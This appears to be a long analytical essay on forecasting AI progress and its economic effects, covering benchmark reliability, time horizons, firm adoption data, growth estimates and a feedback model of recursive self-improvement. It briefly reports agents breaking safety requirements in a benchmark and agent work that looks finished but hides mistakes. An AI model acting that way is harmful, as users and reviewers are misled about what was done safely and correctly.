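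These percentages can't be averaged into a single level of real-world ability, because each depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. But they show that a model can score well when someone else has gathered the information and still fail when it has to gather it itself.

### Reliability and the cost of checking

Many jobs also require doing the same task correctly every time. ShellBench tests agents on personal errands in a simulated environment of emails, calendars, receipts and fraudulent messages. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If runs were independent, even an agent that succeeded 80% of the time would pass all three only 51% of the time. About a tenth of ShellBench attempts that got a generally correct result broke at least one safety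 requirement.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known graph sets the bar at 50% success and therefore says nothing about reliability. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more. METR's curve shows how much this could matter. With its typical slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has these horizons at higher standards:

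| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 95% | 78 minutes |
| 99% | 11 minutes |

The last two rows are rough, because evaluators have little data on such high success rates. They may also be too pessimistic for experienced users, who can get much better results than average once they have learned which tasks a model reliably completes.

The success rate a user needs depends on how quickly she can catch a failure. Suppose a task would take her T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and she does the task herself whenever it fails. If giving instructions and checking the result take c hours, delegating saves time on average when:

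c < p × T

If an agent succeeds at 23% of three-hour tasks, she can spend up to 41 minutes per task on instructions and checking before she loses time. At 46%, she can spend 83 minutes. This may explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail more often than they succeed. In an internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

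The calculation assumes that she notices every failure. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If she misses one, she also has to deal with any problems it causes later.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work is far larger than most forecasters assume. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to estimate the task length at which their agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than his estimates.

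The two groups of tasks in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. If the middle of each group stands for its length (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale), METR's curve can be drawn through the two success rates:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because it relies on extending the curve far below two hours and because Naam had raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. That allowance is reasonable. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the rest, and if a fifth were impossible, 44 minutes. Both are far below nine hours, so Naam is probably right that this uncertainty doesn't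 change his overall conclusion.

Differences in how people measure human time matter more. METR's times come from people who are new to the material, while the companies' estimates may describe staff who know their own systems. Naam acknowledges that experts could be as much as ten times faster, which would shrink his gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. METR found that its own staff were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, which would leave gaps of about two to eight. At the recent pace of METR's trend, even a factor of eight is less than a year of progress.

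Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. The rough calculation above supports this, since a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown nearly fourfold from March to October. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon because success now depends less on a task's length than it did in March. If many short tasks fail because the agent lacks some piece of information, being able to work for longer won't help much. Changes in what researchers delegate could produce the same pattern. Google has published figures for only one period, so we can't tell from them whether its gap is growing.

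Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's case with METR's study of Anthropic, which found that AI was probably speeding up the company's research a great deal. The two findings are compatible because Naam measures how long an agent can work reliably on its own, whereas researchers run several agents at once, correct them and discard the failures. His measure is more useful for forecasting when a company could leave its agents unsupervised than for judging how much they help now.

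### Measured effects on output

Trials that compare people's work with and without AI measure that help more directly. In 2025 Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. People can therefore think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down, which is a reason for caution about surveys like OpenAI's.

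The trial used tools from early 2025. In follow-up results that METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The real savings were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the follow-up missed some of the tasks where AI helped most. As tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them, which makes randomised trials less informative.

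Faster work on one task doesn't guarantee a better project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. Adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Their code also showed lasting increases in complexity and in warnings from automatic checks. The researchers found that these problems contributed to the later slowdown.

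Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) followed AI's effect from code to finished software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. A forecaster who counted lines of code would have greatly overestimated the effect on what users received.

### The bottleneck formula

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between coding activity and releases. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction f of it s times faster. That part now takes f/s, the rest still takes 1 − f, and output per unit of time becomes:

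output = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. A tenfold speed-up of half the work gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times the output. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, output is 5.3 times as high:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
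| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI already speeds up half of a job tenfold, making that half instant would raise output by only 10%, because the other half still takes as long as before. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the job would nearly triple output. A benchmark usually measures how well a model does one kind of task, so a rising score may be a poor guide to how much of a job AI can speed up.

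The formula also fits the software data. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase in coding activity, which is the top of a range, and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding.

Checking AI's work also takes time. If AI does half of a job ten times as fast as people did, but checking the result takes a fifth as long as that half used to take, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.65 of its original time. Output is then about 1.5 times as high, compared with about 1.8 times without checking.

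OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research. As automation advances, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and limit progress. Computing power may also limit progress. OpenAI's 46% success rate can't simply be used as f, because it covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and failed attempts can take up their time.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but in practice they adapt. If experiments become easy to run, a researcher may get around part of the bottleneck by running twenty rough ones instead of planning two carefully. The table also shows how a sudden jump could follow a long period of modest gains. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, raising that share from 50% to 90% takes output from 2 times to 10 times the original level, and raising it from 90%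 to 99% takes output from 10 times to 100 times. A forecaster who extended the early gains would miss the jump, and its timing depends on the tasks that AI still can't do.

### Tasks AI cannot do yet

For those tasks there is often no trend to extrapolate. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to forecast tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but that it works badly for tasks AI can't do at all or does very poorly. Writing inference code, with a score of 25%, is in the first group, and the finance and law tasks on which nearly every model scored zero are in the second. Models can also get better at the individual steps of a long task while still scoring zero on the whole task.

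Erdil's evidence is mostly historical cases in which people expected a better version of the AI they already had. When Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 which jobs computers could take over, they assumed that computers could do only what programmers had set out in explicit procedures. Machine learning soon proved them wrong. Later economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, just before models began to generate text and images. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

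Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain instead. The brain shows that a certain amount of computing power and experience is enough for any mental task people can do, and developers can already supply both for most tasks. They lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take a total of between 10³⁰ operations, which is about the most developers could have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, a generous upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every tenfold step in that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the fifteen steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model could be wrong, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

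The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that every step is equally likely, which no direct evidence supports. The method is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will learn first. Erdil expected AI to learn scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution has had far longer to give people efficient methods for perceiving and moving. OpenAI's claims in mathematics in autumn 2026 fit that expectation, if the proofs are correct.

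The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a claimed solution of a Millennium Prize Problem three years later. But other kinds of work may not progress the same way, because computers can't check a legal opinion or a research plan as easily as a proof. Past surprises make it unsafe to assume that AI will keep scoring zero on a task, but they don't show which tasks it will improve on next.

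## Can the spread of AI through firms and the economy be forecast?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. It has to be forecast separately, because a firm can ignore a working tool for years, or pay for it and gain little. So far, firms have predicted their own use of AI six months ahead fairly well, while outside forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue. Estimates of what AI will add to economic growth differ more than tenfold, and nobody can check most of them before 2030.

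### S-curves and electric motors

The share of firms using a new technology usually follows an S-curve. A few firms try it, others copy them, and growth slows once most of the firms that want it have it. In the simplest model, growth depends on how many firms already use the technology and how many still might:

dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A/K)

A is the share of firms using it, K is the share that will ever use it, and r sets the speed. The solution is the logistic curve again, and early data are no better at fixing the ceiling here than they were for time horizons. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of Census Bureau data, shows AI use among American firms rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026. Here are two curves through those points:

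| | Every firm eventually adopts | 40% of firms eventually adopt |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| September 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| One year later | 35% | 31% |
| Five years later | 80% | 40% |

Adoption can also come well before most of the benefit. The standard example is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

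A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, so owners packed the machines close together on several floors. Many early adopters replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a sound building to get these advantages, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

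Firms that use AI have to make similar changes, giving it access to their records, deciding who checks its work and who answers for its mistakes, and redrawing jobs around the tasks it can do. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Because these organisational changes cost money before they pay off, measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Sarma and colleagues list it among the possible causes of a slow transformation.

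### How many firms use AI?

The main American data series on firms' use of AI comes from a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Its wording has greatly affected the results. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% reported using AI in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 under the new wording, and 40.7% by October (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A trend line drawn across the change would count much of the new wording's effect as growth.

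Willison was updating a September 2025 chart that seemed to show large firms abandoning AI, with reported use falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Reported use has risen steadily since the new series began, so the dip was probably noise or a short pause. The series may now have another break, because an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question starting on 19 October 2026.

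Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025. About 18% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The third survey questions senior leaders, and TechInformed reports its result as 78%, weighted toward larger employers. TechInformed attributes the gap between 18% and 78% to this weighting, since large firms adopt earlier and employ most people. But when Census Bureau researchers weighted their own survey by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), they got 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest must come from differences in who answers and what counts as use.

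A forecast that "half of firms will use AI by 2028" could therefore already be true or still be in doubt, depending on the measure. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may not be typical. On the Census measure, even the faster of the two curves above reaches half only around the end of 2028.

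None of these figures measures how much a firm uses AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week.

### Grading the forecasts

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these forecasts with what happened. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but TechInformed reports that it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI by the second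 quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that forecasts of AI use were within two percentage points on average, although accuracy varied greatly between industries. That error is small now, but it was large when fewer than one firm in ten used AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI by mid-year (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a two-point error would have been more than a fifth of that share.

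Firms' most recent forecasts of their own AI use look slightly low. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. By late September, 24.6% of firms were using it. These are still good forecasts, but many firms were reporting a decision they had already made, an advantage they lack over longer periods.

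AI revenue has beaten most forecasts. The leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 by Todd's count, but Allen reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by only 68% in the year to September. Most of the revenue growth therefore came from existing customers spending more, and from consumers and foreign firms. A revenue forecast based on the number of adopters would have been much too low. But revenue measures what customers pay, including for experiments that fail, so it is a poor guide to what they gain.

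Measured gains are still small. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Only 37% reported any positive effect on operating profit, which McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* describes as flat. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

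The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. There is some reason to discount both forecasts, because Highfill and Samuels often found no clear link between the reasons firms gave in 2019 for adopting AI and later results in their industries. The industry data are coarse, though, so some firms may have achieved their aims without a visible effect on the data.

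Official statistics could also miss a real effect, because the American national accounts have no separate line for AI. Highfill and Samuels tried to measure AI's effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Using their main model, they found that AI raises productivity, but this result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI had become widespread.

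### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI affects jobs concerns early-career workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. An August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap at 19%.

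*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over the original result. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, the firms using it should have cut back most. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States was broadly stable. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen, though they normally would if employers simply wanted less labour. Firms may instead be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. In Highfill and Samuels' industry data, AI is instead associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, though that estimate is not robust either.

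The decline among young workers in exposed jobs looks real, since researchers have found it in two countries. It is much less certain how much of it AI caused, because hiring in those occupations also depends on demand and on how firms organise their work. A 19% fall among these workers would also be hard to see in national employment totals. If they made up 2% of all employment, it would lower the total by less than 0.4%.

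Forecasts of unemployment in 2030 vary widely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects 5% in 2030, and 6% even if AI progress is very fast.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The most cited low estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy turns labour and capital into output. Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.1%. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four numbers:

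gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × labour saved per task

Acemoglu's first draft fills it in as follows:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay.
2. It will be worth using on 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy (0.20 × 0.23).
3. It cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the average from early experiments. Labour is about 57% of the cost, so the total saving is 15.4% (0.27 × 0.57).
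4. The gain is 4.6% × 15.4%, or 0.71%.

This is the total over ten years, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses, so the annual gain is about 0.07%. Acemoglu then lowers the total to less than 0.55% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller savings on tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

The 23% is probably the easiest input to question. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated where a system would cost less than the workers it replaced, and falling prices could raise that share a lot. If AI were worth using on 80% of exposed tasks, it would affect 16% of the economy. The gain would still be modest, at 2.5% over ten years, or about 0.25% a year, which is three and a half times the original figure.

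Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and get a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. No single input can explain the difference, because raising only one of the four to 100% gives at most 3.5% over the decade, about half of their estimate. But the formula multiplies the inputs, so if all four were too low by a factor of 1.8, the result would be too low by a factor of about ten. Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technological revolutions, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

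Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. Aghion and Bunel point out that neither of their own estimates counts the use of AI to produce new ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* considers this omission the largest fault in Acemoglu's paper and argues that even a mild shift in research from labour to computing could double productivity growth. Noahpinion finds a tension between the paper and Acemoglu's later work, which concludes that countries short of young workers develop more labour-saving technology and have faster productivity growth.

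The formula is sound for modest savings on a fixed list of tasks, but its inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023. The exposure figure rests on judgments of what models like GPT-4 could do, and the savings come from experiments with models of that time or earlier. A figure for 2034 would require forecasting these inputs first, and therefore AI capabilities as well as diffusion.

### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress

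Karger and colleagues tried to separate those two forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy first with no conditions attached and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

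- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant, able to do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days.

A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, but respondents were free to assume that firms would be slow to use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are the median forecasts of annual GDP growth, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario where the paper gives both:

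| | 2025–29, no condition | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, no condition | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

For 2025–29, economists expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, compared with about 2.4% recently. They forecast that total factor productivity would grow 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year faster than it has recently. If AI accounts for the whole rise, their forecasts fall between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel.

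The effect before 2030 is small partly because the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, while the growth figures cover the five years before that. Even in the rapid scenario, the economy would have had little time to respond. By 2045–49 in that scenario, AI better than people at most tasks would have existed for at least 15 years, yet the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%, below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

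The economists' main reason was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that they cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They expect larger effects on work than on growth. In their unconditional forecast, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 58.3% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, it falls to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

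Individual economists' own uncertainty accounted for 84% of the total variation in the growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for another 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. However, the 0.3% is small partly because most respondents thought growth would differ by only about a percentage point between scenarios. Some of the 16% may also reflect different interpretations of the rapid scenario.

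Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. Its interface displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past rates. Some forecasts were also far from the medians. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That would make the economy about 260 times larger, whereas growth of 3.5% a year would double it.

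Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, model growth to 2030 and get a similarly wide range. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario requires only that AI be able to do such work. Much of the gap between 15% and 3.3% therefore comes from an assumption about how widely AI is put to use.

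### A normal technology or a remote worker?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, over decades, though they expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet. They say new methods must first become products, then people must learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws must change to suit them. Better models speed up only the first step. Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators want evidence, which accumulates slowly.

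Radiology fits this account. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) notes that ten years after Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, the radiologists' American professional body called staff shortages its biggest challenge. Besides reading scans, radiologists interpret ambiguous results, plan treatment with colleagues, talk to patients and carry legal responsibility, so software that reads scans well replaces only part of the job.

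Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a much faster spread once AI can act as a "drop-in remote worker". Such a system would join a firm as a new employee does, with an email account, access to the files and a manager, so the firm would not need to redesign its work first. American employers already take on roughly five million people a month, so they know how to absorb new workers quickly. Aschenbrenner also thinks that firms will put off integrating weaker models, which would make the jump sharper when a better one arrives. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites his view that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

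The adoption data can't settle this, because they describe tools that people have to direct and check, and both sides would predict slow integration of those tools. The near-zero scores in finance and law on SemiAnalysis's test suggest that a remote worker of this kind did not yet exist in those fields in late 2026. If one did, the first sign would probably be firms moving from trial to full integration in months. The gap between using AI and integrating it is still wide.

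Even a perfect remote worker would not remove every delay. A hospital would still need someone to take legal responsibility, and a builder would still need people or robots on site. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for new firms, which have no old routines to change. In David's history, many of the gains from electricity came only after firms built new factories, which took years to finance and build. A new software or accounting firm designed around AI could open within weeks, and its older competitors would then have to adapt or lose customers.

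## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research?

Extrapolating a trend is reliable only while the causes of progress keep changing as they did before. That may not hold for AI research, because AI models now write much of the code and help run many of the experiments that lead to the next models. If better models speed up research, the growth rate of AI capabilities depends partly on the capabilities themselves. The trend could then steepen year after year, or it could flatten if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI raises researchers' productivity.

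AI speeding up AI research is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term's meaning varies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history. Others reserve it for AI that has fully automated its own development. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", progress that speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

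### A model with feedback

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let R be research effort, which combines the work of people, AI agents and experiments. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate of A is:

g = k × R / A^β

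Here k is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the rate at which the same effort produces further gains. Progress slows if effort is constant and β is positive. To keep progress steady, effort has to rise by β% for every 1% rise in efficiency. This matches what has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research.

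Now suppose that more efficient training gives better models, which add to research effort. Let L be the fixed contribution of people and computing power, and let effort rise by γ% for each 1% rise in efficiency:

R = L × A^γ

Putting this into the first equation gives:

g = k × L × A^(γ − β)

If γ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If the two are equal, growth is exponential and an ordinary trend line works. If γ is smaller than β, progress slows even though AI is helping.

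In this model, AI that can design better AI doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But a company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow, if each improvement increased the difficulty of finding the next one by more than it increased the AI's ability to find it. Progress could also start accelerating while people still do much of the work.

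### All the doublings in 20 months

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(γ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − γ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes four months. If γ exceeds β by 0.32, each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, and the total time for all of them is:

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

However many doublings there are, they all fit into 20 months. If γ is instead smaller than β by 0.14, each doubling takes 1.1 times as long as the last:

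| Doublings completed | Each takes 0.8 times as long | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.1 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 7.2 months | 8 months | 8.4 months |
| 5 | 13.4 months | 20 months | 24.4 months |
| 10 | 17.9 months | 40 months | 63.7 months |
| 20 | 19.8 months | 80 months | 229 months |

After two doublings, the accelerating case is only about five weeks ahead of the slowing one. Nobody could detect that gap today, because the estimates of annual efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. After one year, efficiency has grown 17-fold in the accelerating case, eightfold in the steady case and sevenfold in the slowing case. Six months later, it has grown about 1,300-fold, 23-fold and 15-fold. A forecaster who waited for the accelerating case to get one doubling ahead of the steady case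 would wait almost a year, leaving about eight months before efficiency in the accelerating case becomes infinite.

Past data are not much help in choosing between the columns. METR found that hyperbolic curves, the shape of the accelerating case, fitted its time horizons up to early 2025 worse than an exponential did. But AI contributed little to AI research for most of that period, so a feedback loop would hardly have shown up in the curve.

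### Limits outside the equation

Efficiency can't actually grow to infinity in 20 months, as it does in the accelerating case. The tenth doubling in that case takes 16 days and the twentieth takes less than two, but researchers need time to run experiments and train models, however clever the designs. If no doubling could take less than a month, efficiency would grow about 2,300-fold in 20 months. That is still about 70 times the 32-fold growth of the steady case, so the old trend line would be far too low even with this limit.

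Computing power for experiments may be the tightest constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If automated researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments, a shortage of chips would slow the feedback loop only a little. If they can't, even a million of them would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use price differences to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

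Some kinds of improvement also have low limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. AI is probably best at this sort of work, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. It is probably worst at designing new kinds of model, where testing an idea may take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI makes the easy improvements and then stalls on the harder ones.

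Other work that people do is hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But judgments about which work is hard to automate have often been wrong. The same article points out that designing algorithms seemed one of the jobs safer from automation until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

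But the simple model understates the total feedback in one way, because it holds chips and data fixed. Better models earn more money, which buys more of both for the next round. This financial loop is slower, though, because factories and power plants take years to build.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Most evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the AI companies themselves. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, up from "low single-digits" before its coding agent launched in February 2025. This measures Claude's share of the code, which could reach 100% without the company doing any better research.

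Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by METR researcher Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain in value is much smaller than eightfold, presumably because people ask for more code when it is easy to get, including code they would not have bothered to write themselves.

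Staff give far higher figures when asked directly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

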